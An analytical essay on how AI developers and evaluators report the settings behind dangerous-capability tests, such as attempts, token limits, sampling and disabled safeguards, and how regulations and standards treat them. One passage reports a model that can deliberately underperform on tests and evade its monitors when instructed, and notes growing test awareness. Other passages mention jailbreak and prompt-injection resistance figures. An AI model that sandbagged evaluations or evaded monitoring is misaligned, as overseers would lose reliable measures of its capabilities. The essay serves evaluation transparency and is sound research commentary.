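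Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. It named METR as the tester in the summary for Mythos 5.1 but named no tester in the one for Opus 5.5. Consistency is also weak evidence when a test is imprecise. For example, METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were so far apart that they could fit very different views of the model. Readers would learn more from the tester's estimate and its margin of error.

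OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the evaluations behind each threshold assessment from "Additional informational assessments" in its cyber, biology and self-improvement sections. This helps readers see which tests matter most for the decision, and so which settings to check first.

Disclosing attempt budgets is especially useful for self-improvement results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. OpenAI needs better evidence about budgets for its finding about Sol, because a larger budget might have let Sol meet the threshold but couldn't have undone Astra's successes.

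Even a complete list of settings doesn't show that the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in a test without detection when OpenAI instructs it to do so and pushes it to evade its monitors. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But thezvi notes, citing the later card, that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is in a test. A developer that relies on a low score therefore has to present evidence that the model didn't deliberately underperform, as well as its attempt budget.

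### What "without safeguards" covers

A report should also specify which protections were off during a test. Some protections are separate systems, such as filters that block dangerous requests before the model's answer reaches the user. Others come from training the model to refuse. If only the filters are off, the model may still refuse a task that it could do.

For the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic tested how the model responds to malicious requests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The model still refused some requests, but at a lower rate than any other model in the comparison. For a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic instead used a helpful-only version with reduced safety training. This version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

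Each choice suits its test, because the first measures how the ordinary model behaves, including its refusals, while the second measures what the model can do, which refusals would hide. If both were described only as "without safeguards", a reader could easily mistake a result about willingness for one about ability.

### Corrections after publication

Developers sometimes report their own settings incorrectly. Anthropic lists corrections at the front of its system cards, and several from 2026 concern sampling settings or attempt budgets.

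| Card | First version | Correction | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.72% on BrowseComp, a web research test | 74.01%, after better detection of cheating | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear name for Anthropic's own version of ECI, an index of general capability | New name to separate it from the public index | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | "a 1M token limit" on one test | "an unlimited token budget" | 6 |
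| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at max effort | It did best at high effort | 2 |

These corrections mostly concern general benchmarks, but the same mistakes could happen in a dangerous capability test, where they would matter more. The correction to the Anthropic card for Opus 4.8 changes the meaning of a low score, because an agent with no token limit can't have failed by running out of tokens.

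According to the effort correction in Anthropic's card for Fable 5, the model got its best result on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small business, at a setting below max effort. An evaluator who ran only max effort would have missed that result.

In the Sonnet 4.6 entry, Anthropic says that its improved cheating detection flagged nine more answers in the best single-agent setup, and that it marked them as incorrect instead of rerunning the questions. It didn't recheck the other single-agent setups, so their scores may still include credit for cheating, which would make the best setup look slightly worse by comparison.

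OpenAI keeps a similar log. On September 22, it revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores to correct a "misconfiguration", but the entry omits the setting involved and the old scores. Anthropic's entries are more useful because most include both the old and new versions. Citations of a card should include the date of the version used, since a quoted token limit may have changed within a week.

### Comparing one card with the next

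Developers also change their tests between models. In the Astra card's section on responses to harmful requests, OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards generally aren't directly comparable with the new ones. It also says its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may therefore differ slightly from the version in its own card.

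The safest comparison is between two models in the same card, provided OpenAI used the same settings for both. A trend drawn from one score per card may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

The Astra card also reports an attempt budget well, though in a test of safeguards. OpenAI measured how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusal training, and reports the results by the number of attempts the attacker gets. If the attacker has *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. This is the defender's pass^k, and subtracting it from 1 gives the attacker's pass@k.

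For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent, OpenAI instead reports the defender's average success rate per query, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would succeed at least once 98% of the time at the lower rate and 19% of the time at the higher one. The real figures could differ a lot because some attacks work far better than others. Reporting results by attacker budget avoids assuming independence.

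OpenAI could report cyber capability by plotting the share of tasks solved at least once against the number of runs. Readers could then choose the number of runs that fits the attacker they are worried about.

### What developers have reason to withhold

Irregular leaves out technical details of the vulnerabilities that Astra discovered because some may still be present in systems in use. This is a good reason to withhold those details but not the test settings, because knowing that each challenge had ten runs of 50 million tokens wouldn't help an attacker find the vulnerabilities.

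Publishing budgets could still help attackers a little by showing them how much they would need to spend. AISI evidently considered that risk acceptable for Zero Energy, where it published the median time and cost of a successful run. The result was highly sensitive because the models had just beaten AISI's hardest test. Irregular could publish run counts and token limits for FrontierCyber while keeping every vulnerability confidential.

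## What reporting standards and laws ask for

Evaluators earn full credit under STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, only if they state the run counts and token limits that Irregular left out. Official rules in the EU and California also cover dangerous capability results, but in more general terms. In the EU, the detailed version goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

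### STREAM's two levels of detail

STREAM appeared in August 2025. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, Stanford, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and GovAI, which studies AI policy. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum level of a criterion and a full point for meeting the higher level. These four matter most for settings and attempts:

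| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version tested, whether it matches the released one, and its safeguards | An estimate of the difference in capability, if the released version had no test |
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling strategy (such as best-of-n), tools and scaffold | Limits on tokens or time, sampling parameters such as temperature, and the prompt design process |
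| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Other test conditions | Results under major variations, or a statement that there were none | Summary statistics for each variation, or a reason for having none |

A developer could meet the minimum for elicitation and uncertainty without reporting a token limit, temperature or number of runs. It would be enough to say how it prompted the model, note that it took one answer per question with no tools or scaffold, and give a confidence interval.

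A report loses only half a point for omitting the limits and temperature, and another half for omitting the number of runs. Some of the 28 criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones, so a test with one kind of grading and one kind of baseline has to meet at most 23. An otherwise perfect report would still get 22 points out of 23, or 96%, if a reader simply added them up. Someone checking a rule-out claim should look at the elicitation and uncertainty criteria separately.

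McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of excellent reporting for each criterion. In the elicitation example, the evaluator generates five answers per question, keeps the highest-scoring one, and generates up to three more for questions with low scores. Each answer can use up to 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds. A reader can tell from these details how generous the rule is. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time would count as solved 41% of the time after five attempts and 57% after eight. But the example doesn't give a temperature, even though the criterion names it, so even people writing a standard can easily miss a setting.

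Their example of varied test conditions changes two settings at once. The model scores 52.6% on average over five runs with the standard limits, and 63.7% with extended limits and the best of five runs. Without a result that changes only one setting, readers can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the longer limits and how much from keeping the best run.

Information earns credit only if it is in the model report itself. A rule like this would have helped readers of CAISI's DeepSeek V4 results, who had to look up the meaning of "weighted tokens" in an earlier report.

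### Using STREAM for cyber and autonomy tests

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemical and biological benchmarks, but they say many of its criteria also matter for cyber and self-improvement tests, and that extending it to those tests would be relatively straightforward. The elicitation and uncertainty criteria would carry over with almost no change. STREAM already has some rules for reporting agent tests, such as describing the scaffold, the tools and how the evaluator judges success.

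A cyber version of STREAM would mostly not need the criteria on human graders, because software can check a flag. It would need new items for submissions per run, which tokens count toward a limit, the share of runs that hit that limit, and the treatment of crashes and cheating, since the elicitation and uncertainty criteria don't name these. A careful evaluator might report some of them anyway, because STREAM's scoring criterion calls for any detail that isn't obvious and could meaningfully affect results. But evaluators may disagree about whether a crashed run is worth mentioning, and a named item would settle it.

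McCaslin and colleagues call the standard version 1 and expect to revise it. They tested a near-final draft by having five people use it to score two recent model reports, then clarified the wording in response.

### Reporting a curve instead of one score

For full credit under STREAM, a report must state the limit under which a score was obtained. McFadyen and colleagues go further and recommend that evaluators report capability as a function of compute, state their protocol choices explicitly, and compare model generations using the same protocol over the same range of compute.

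They want evaluators to publish results at both high and low budgets. High budgets indicate what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, while low budgets show how accessible the capability is to someone with little money. Reporting only the score at a single large limit would hide differences at low budgets. If two models both reach 60% at 50 million tokens, but one already scores 50% at 1 million and the other 5%, the first is much more useful to an attacker with little money.

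The recommendation on protocol choices covers several details about agents that STREAM omits, such as the number of submissions per run. Protocol choices also affect how to read the curve, which can level off because a turn cap or timeout stops the agents, even if more tokens would have helped.

In their March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular called on evaluators to report token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time constraints, so that readers can tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or overly tight limits. Their list doesn't include the number of attempts, which STREAM covers.

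An evaluator can state the limits in a sentence and draw the curve below the existing limit from the logs. Extending the curve above that limit, or rerunning old models at a matched budget, requires new experiments, which cost money.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter's obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

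Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the EU's AI Act. But the Code itself states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

Signatories to the Code promise to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. The Code lists "adapting test-time compute" as one way to do this, along with scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompting. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering or acting, so the term covers token budgets and arguably repeated attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the term this broadly, giving flexible token limits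 and pass@5 results as examples.

The Code sets no minimum number of tokens or runs, but it says that evaluation teams need enough compute for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs", which comes close to specifying an attempt budget. The standard can rise without an amendment because the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A limit of 2.5 million tokens may have met that definition for cyber tests in early 2025, but it would be hard to defend after AISI and Irregular's results.

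The Code also requires elicitation to match what the relevant attackers could do. It doesn't say how much money those attackers have, but it does require developers' security to consider groups trying to steal the model that are comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If people misusing a model had similar resources, 1% of their budget would pay for roughly 1,000 runs at AISI's average of \$10 each. A developer that made ten runs would then be simulating a far weaker attacker than the one its security team plans for.

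### What EU regulators and the public receive

The Code requires detailed reporting to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. By the time a developer releases a model, the Office must normally have access to a report with all the relevant evaluation results, an account of how the developer ran and scored each test, and a description of the elicitation. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to. The report must also compare scores across evaluation settings, which could include different token limits, and describe the resources that the evaluation teams had. The Code doesn't list temperature, attempts or token limits as separate items, so they are only implied.

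The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. If these are full transcripts of agents' runs, they could reveal a tight limit that the description omits. If half of all runs hit the limit, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five random transcripts would show it. If only 13% did, as in McFadyen and colleagues' TerminalBench runs with feedback, the chance would be about 50%. Five transcripts can therefore help detect a badly chosen limit, but they are far too few to measure how often it affected the outcome.

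Developers must keep a more detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years and provide it if the AI Office asks. They must also update their report when a model's capabilities change materially, and the Code gives an increase in inference compute as an example. A developer that tested an agent with 10 million tokens and later sold runs of 100 million could need a new assessment, even if the model was the same.

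The public gets much less information. Developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results, but a developer could provide these without giving any run counts.

A developer can skip the public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for each risk. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. McFadyen and colleagues' recommendation to compare models over a range of budgets is especially important here because newer models usually gain more from extra tokens. A new model could match the old one on a small token budget and be well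 ahead on a large one. The Code calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error, but it doesn't require the comparison to include large budgets.

The Code requires outside testing before release unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the developer tried and failed to find a qualified evaluator. Independent evaluators should receive the model with the fewest safeguards available, relevant past results and enough compute, so they can test a higher limit themselves instead of relying on the developer's description. The developer must give the evaluators' available reports to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality.

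### California and official guidance

California relies more on public reports. Under SB 53, every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The report must include basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above \$500 million have heavier duties. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says that major companies must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of third parties.

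Neither account lists attempts, token limits or sampling settings among the required contents. Any duty to report them is at most implied, though a developer could argue that a sound summary needs them. Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts California's public reports with EU disclosures that go directly to regulators. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the EU Code also provides for public summaries and California also has a confidential channel.

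Under California's *SB 53*, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. An amendment removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a California Assembly analysis. Budgets could matter a lot in these assessments, since a developer can give its own agents far more tokens than most customers would pay for.

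The same amendments exempted false or misleading statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that reports temperature 0, unaware that its software ignored the setting, would probably have a defence. This should make developers less afraid to publish exact settings, but it also gives them less reason to check that the settings took effect.

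US federal guidance is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft from CAISI, which is part of the agency. The notice says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a Princeton University group offered its research on how reliably agents perform, which a single pass@1 score does little to measure.

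NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July of that year. The document excludes tests of agents from its scope because scaffolds, isolated test environments and agent reliability raise extra questions. NAAIMES says many of the practices still apply to agents and directs evaluators to the NIST draft and a METR protocol for more detail. Evaluators of cyber agents therefore have to assemble their guidance from several voluntary documents.

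The table compares who receives information under the main standards and rules.

| Source | Public | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Attempts and budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Everything except sensitive details | No separate report | Sensitive details, in return for a public statement | Named |
| AISI and Irregular | Token, turn, cost and time limits | No separate report | No separate report | Budgets named, attempts not |
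| Code of Practice, European Commission | Summary, with removals and exceptions | Full results, elicitation and samples | Model access, past results and compute | Compute and reruns named, specific numbers implied |
| SB 53, California Legislature | Summary of risk assessments | Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Role described in the public report | Implied at most |

### Testing the objections item by item

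Developers have reasons to resist fuller disclosure, but most of those reasons apply to only a few of the items these standards ask for.

Cost is a problem for large budgets and repeated runs. At \$429 per run, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, the 300 failures needed to bring the upper bound on pass@10 below 10% would cost about \$129,000 for one task. But high costs are no reason to omit the settings of runs that a developer has already paid for. Here is a full disclosure for the invented flag task, with sampling settings added:

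> We ran the model ten times at temperature 1.0 and high effort, with up to three submissions and 2 million total tokens per run. We excluded one run that crashed. Of the other nine, three succeeded, one used all its submissions and five reached the token limit.

An evaluator who can't afford a large budget for every task can use a large budget on a random sample of tasks. Suppose a model failed 100 tasks under a tight limit, and each longer run costs \$429. Retrying all 100 would cost about \$43,000, while retrying ten at random would cost about \$4,300. If the model failed all ten again, the 95% upper bound on its average success rate across the 100 tasks would be 26%. That bound is too high to rule out the capability, but it is much more informative than having no long runs.

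Commercial secrecy is a better argument for withholding prompts, scaffold code and fine-tuning data than for withholding sampling settings and attempt budgets. A competitor could copy a prompt that took weeks to develop, but "ten runs of 50 million tokens" gives them nothing to copy. Temperature and effort levels are usually ordinary product settings. A large token budget might suggest that a developer's agents are expensive to run, but customers can measure that cost after release. Evaluators who use a public scaffold have even less to hide, and McCaslin and colleagues accept the scaffold's name in place of a description.

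Public reports still need to describe a private scaffold in general terms, because a budget means little if the agent can't use it. A report can withhold the code but say that the scaffold summarises the transcript after 130,000 tokens, so readers know how the agent can keep working.

Some details could help attackers, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards and transcripts of successful attacks. A success curve could also show an attacker when to stop a run and start again to use the fewest tokens per success. In the flag task, raising the limit from 1 million to 1.7 million tokens roughly halves the tokens used per success. That would help an attacker, but the attacker could also find the best limit after a few dozen runs. The number of runs and the maximum budget don't reveal the best stopping point. If a curve seems too sensitive, an evaluator can instead publish the limit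 and the share of runs that reached it.

Publishing a protocol might also let developers tune their models to it. A developer may benefit from a low score on a dangerous capability test, for instance if a higher one would lead to stronger safeguards or a delayed release. It could pick a token limit that keeps the model just below the threshold. But a developer running its own test already knows the limit, so withholding it from the public wouldn't prevent this. Disclosure would at least let readers notice that the limit was low.

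The concern is more serious when an outside evaluator uses the same protocol every time. A developer could keep a model under the threshold at that budget without reducing what it can do at larger ones. The evaluator can make this harder by testing at several budgets, choosing one of them at random, and publishing the settings only after the test.

### Different details for different readers

McCaslin and colleagues propose a way to handle details that really are sensitive. The developer leaves them out of the public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. The EU Code provides a similar split, with a full report for the regulator and a summary for the public. For the items that matter most here, a reasonable division would be:

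| Item | What it could reveal | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, submissions, counting rule and exclusions | Very little beyond the score | Public |
| Token, turn, time and cost limits, and the share of runs each one ended | The rough price of an attempt | Public |
| Temperature, effort and model version | Mostly ordinary product settings | Public |
| Success curve | The cheapest place to stop and restart | Public, unless the evaluator gives a specific reason |
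| Prompts, scaffold code and fine-tuning data | Commercial methods, and sometimes ways around safeguards | Regulator or outside evaluator |
| Transcripts and solutions to private tasks | Attack techniques and test answers | Regulator or outside evaluator |

The main risk is that developers move harmless numbers into the confidential part. The EU Code allows this to some extent, because it specifies what developers may remove from a public summary but not which numbers have to stay. A list of items that always remain public would fix this, and the first three rows of the table could serve as that list.

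Confidential reports are also useful only if someone has time to study them. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting warned on the Future of Life Institute page that the AI Office needed many more technical staff. They supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

An outside evaluator's statement should be specific for the same reason. Readers have to take "We reviewed the elicitation and found it rigorous" on trust, because they can't examine the judgement behind it. A more useful statement would be that the evaluator read 50 random transcripts, confirmed the stated token limit in the logs, and reran ten failed tasks with five times the budget. A developer could publish these details without revealing any prompts.

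## Whether outsiders can reproduce the results

Outsiders can check a published score in three ways, and a result can pass one check but fail another. They can recompute the score from the evaluator's run records, rerun the same protocol on the same model, or build their own test and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can uncover |
|---|---|---|
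| Recompute the score | The outcome of every run, plus the counting and curve-fitting rules | Calculation mistakes, and results that depend on one choice of rule |
| Rerun the protocol | The tasks, scaffold, settings, model version and enough money | Faulty runs, undisclosed settings and luck |
| Test the conclusion independently | A precise claim, access to the model, and different tasks or a different scaffold | Conclusions that depend on the design of the original test |

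### Recomputing METR's time horizons

METR has published some of the data behind its time horizons, and outsiders have used it to recalculate them. This requires knowing how METR processes run outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves, because the horizon depends on both. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), for example, METR counted a run as a success if it scored at least 0.8, gave less weight to large families of similar tasks, and added a small penalty to the curve fit to discourage extreme values.

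A mistake in any of these steps changes the result even if every run was sound. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error in the penalty. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

The trend seems less sensitive to the choice of curve. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an independent reanalysis on a personal website, gives a doubling time for the 50% horizon of 121 days with METR's type of curve and 130 days with a more flexible method. For the 80% horizon, the two methods give 121 and 111 days respectively.

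Published data also let outsiders see when part of a curve is based on little evidence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the frontier horizon moved during 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite has since grown from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks at least eight hours long has risen from 14 to 31.

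Recomputing the results can't correct weak data, though. METR measured how long humans take on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, so anyone who refits the curve relies on the same estimates. METR also has more data than it has made public. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, one participant says that a good model would use more than the public columns, and that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

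### Meta's cyber tests

Meta published the code for *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), its suite of security tests, so outsiders could rerun it. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated Meta's protocol, then replaced the scaffold. The rise from 5% to 100% that AI Lab Watch reported comes from their work.

Meta gave the model a program's source code and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning or using tools. Glazunov and Brand's scaffold let the model reason, read code, run scripts, use a debugger and check its answer, over up to 16 steps. The table shows their results on the buffer overflow tests, which give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1.

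| Model | Meta's score | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | New scaffold, 1 attempt | New scaffold, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Not tested | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not tested | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The rerun roughly matched Meta's low scores. On a second set of tests, which involve more advanced memory errors, the scores were almost identical. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 both times, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.15 in the rerun and 0.14 in Meta's test. Meta's numbers were therefore reproducible, and the rerun alone gave no reason to doubt them.

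The jump from 5% to 100% came from both a new scaffold and extra attempts, since GPT-4 Turbo needed ten attempts to reach 100%. With one attempt, the scaffold raised its score from 2% to 71%. With Meta's prompt, using 20 attempts instead of one added only 18 percentage points. Even thousands of attempts would probably not have closed the gap, because every success with that prompt earned only half credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off around 50%.

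For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the extra attempts also added 0.18, but the new scaffold added only 0.03 on a single attempt. Part of the reason may be that Meta's instructions never mentioned exploiting a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to do so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Settings and scaffold aren't completely separate, because the new scaffold also gave the model more turns. Raising the limit from 16 steps to 32 increased Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the memory tests from 0.60 to 0.76, with 20 attempts in both cases.

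The scoring software also affected the results. On the memory tests, the model had to make a program crash, but some memory errors don't reliably cause a crash. When Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects such errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found an unintended shortcut that made some of the tests too easy. Removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55, so the shortcut accounted for part of the apparent improvement.

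Meta had concluded from its low scores that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense" in their current state. Glazunov and Brand also thought models needed substantial progress before they would meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Meta's conclusion may well have been right in 2024, but its test couldn't support that conclusion, because a much more capable model could have scored almost as badly under the same restrictions. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, an earlier post by AI Lab Watch's writer, Meta later listed the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation in CyberSecEval 3 but kept the same method.

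### The gap on RE-Bench

AI Lab Watch reported that Anthropic's RE-Bench score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 (a common name for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet) was 0.21, while METR's was 0.51. The cause of this gap is much less clear.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports an average score of 0.2386 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four RE-Bench tasks. It describes the improvement over an older model as very mild and within the noise, which fits a score of 0.21 for that model. Anthropic says its scores aren't comparable with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences", which it doesn't explain.

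AI Lab Watch blames Anthropic's elicitation, though its writer admitted in the earlier post that they had not investigated how METR reported its results. METR's reporting method matters because METR usually splits a time budget among several RE-Bench runs and keeps the best score. It used 30-minute runs for DeepSeek-V3, and different run lengths and scaffolds for other models.

That rule could produce a gap this large on its own. A model that scores 0.7 in 30% of its runs and zero in the rest averages 0.21 per run, but the best of four runs averages 0.53. If METR's 0.51 came from a rule like this and Anthropic's 0.21 was an average of single runs, the two teams' scaffolds could have been equally good.

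The scaffolds may have differed too. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 did significantly better on its autonomy tasks with a more elaborate scaffold, while changing the temperature in small experiments on RE-Bench made no significant difference. This suggests that temperature is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.30, though the evidence comes from only one model. If both teams published scores for individual runs, an outsider could apply one counting rule to both sets. Any remaining gap would come from the scaffold, time limits or other conditions.

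### Reruns since 2025

METR's work on DeepSeek-V3 includes a successful outside rerun, though of a science benchmark, GPQA, rather than a cyber or autonomy test. To check whether DeepSeek's published score was high because the questions had leaked into the training data, METR ran the original questions, a paraphrased version and 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never released. It sampled each question four times at a temperature of 0.5.

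DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same on the paraphrased questions and around 10% higher on the unreleased ones. That difference is about two questions out of 18, so it doesn't show that the unreleased questions were easier for the model. The similar scores make it unlikely that memorised answers explain the published result.

Cyber results are easiest to rerun on public tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) released 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions, and Kassianik and colleagues later used this benchmark to study spending limits. Outsiders can use public tasks to check claims about a model's general cyber skill, but not to confirm its score on a developer's private tasks.

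Live competitions provide fresh tasks but can't be repeated exactly. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov entered GPT-5 in three competitions (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025). In the hardest, it finished 25th, ahead of about 93% of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. They published the prompt and transcripts, so readers can check how the model solved the challenges. A new attempt wouldn't give a comparable rank, because the original teams are no longer competing and some solutions are now public. The organisers of one event also shut down its website soon afterwards, so the researchers couldn't get the solve rate for one challenge.

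Government institutes can avoid some of these problems by testing together. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how institutes from several countries worked to align their methods for testing agents. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). If institutes get different scores on the same tasks, they can compare logs to look for the setting responsible, which members of the public usually can't do.

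### Obstacles that settings can't remove

METR keeps most of its task families private because a later model trained on the solutions could score well without having the skill they test. Outsiders therefore can't run those tasks, even if they know every setting.

Getting access to the tested model is often just as difficult. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on both the production version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a helpful-only version, which the public can't use. An outsider who runs the same tasks on the production model may get refusals on tasks that the helpful-only version attempted. If the evaluator tested a pre-release checkpoint, the final model may perform differently. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't test it.

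Open-weight models avoid the last problem because anyone can keep a copy, but two tests of the same model can still differ. METR ran DeepSeek-V3 through another company's servers and didn't know how DeepSeek's own service handled tool calls, so it had the model write commands as blocks of text. METR thought the model might have performed better with DeepSeek's own tool interface.

Even a well-funded team can have trouble testing a model through its developer's interface. Glazunov and Brand left the Mistral models out of their retest because they couldn't get a multi-step agent to work reliably through Mistral's interface. Developers can also remove sampling options that an earlier test used, as Anthropic has done on some newer models.

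Cost is an obstacle mainly for long runs. Repeating 12 runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's median cost would take about \$5,100, plus the expense of building and operating the network. A university group could probably afford one such test but not a full suite for every new model. Because agents' runs vary randomly even at temperature 0, a cheap rerun with two or three attempts would provide little evidence about whether the original result holds.

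### What the settings still make possible

A reader who can't rerun a test can still check whether its numbers support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet card reports a task in which the model writes a program to remove near-duplicate records. Anthropic set the threshold at 20% of trials scoring above a certain level. The model did so in 4 of 30 trials (13%), which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it.

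Anthropic published the counts, so a reader can work out how close the result is to the 20% threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would succeed in four or fewer of 30 trials about a quarter of the time, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is 28%. The model's true rate could therefore be above the threshold.

The same card is less helpful on cyber tasks. Anthropic reports that the model solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones, "between pass@5 and pass@30". Readers can't tell how much extra attempts raised the score without knowing how many the model had at each task.

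US AISI (2024), the predecessor of CAISI, included the distribution of message counts before submission in its report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The distribution helps readers judge whether the message limit was tight, because it shows whether agents usually submitted well before the limit or just below it.

Disclosed settings also let others run a matched test on another model. An institute with access to the original tasks can give a new model the same number of runs, tokens and submissions. An outsider without those tasks can run both models on Cybench, a public benchmark, with the original limits. This can test a claim that one model is better than the other, though it can't confirm the first model's original score. The evaluator would still need to check for memorised solutions, since newer models have had more opportunity to train on public tasks.

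### A disclosure record for "40% on 50 cyber tasks"

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 40% on 50 cyber tasks. The following record would fit on half a page and reveal nothing about the tasks' solutions.

| Field | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot of 3 March, identical to the released version except for safeguards |
| Safeguards | Refusal training reduced, filters off |
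| Tasks | 50 private capture-the-flag tasks that take experts 10 minutes to 12 hours |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, high reasoning effort |
| Scaffold | Command line and Python, no internet, automatic summaries of long transcripts |
| Runs | 10 per task |
| Submissions | Up to 3 per run, and the agent learns whether each is correct |
| Limit | 5 million total tokens per run, including cached input |
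| Counting rule | Average share of runs that succeed, with crashes as failures |
| Runs stopped by the limit | 42% |

Without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether the model is safely below a threshold of, say, 50%. With ten runs per task, the standard error on these 50 tasks is at most 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% upper bound is about 44%. With one run per task, the standard error could be 6.9 points, which would put the upper bound at about 51%.

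If a report omits the rule for counting success over repeated runs, readers can't tell how often a single run succeeds. A reported score of 40% might be the share of tasks solved at least once in ten runs. If every task were equally hard, each run would then succeed only about 5% of the time, and an attacker would need about 20 runs per success on average, instead of the 2.5 needed if 40% were the success rate of a single run.

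A reader can't judge whether 40% is near the model's ceiling without knowing what share of runs the limit stopped. In this example, extra tokens could leave the score at 40% or raise it to as much as 82%. If every failed run had ended with the agent giving up, a higher limit alone would have made no difference.

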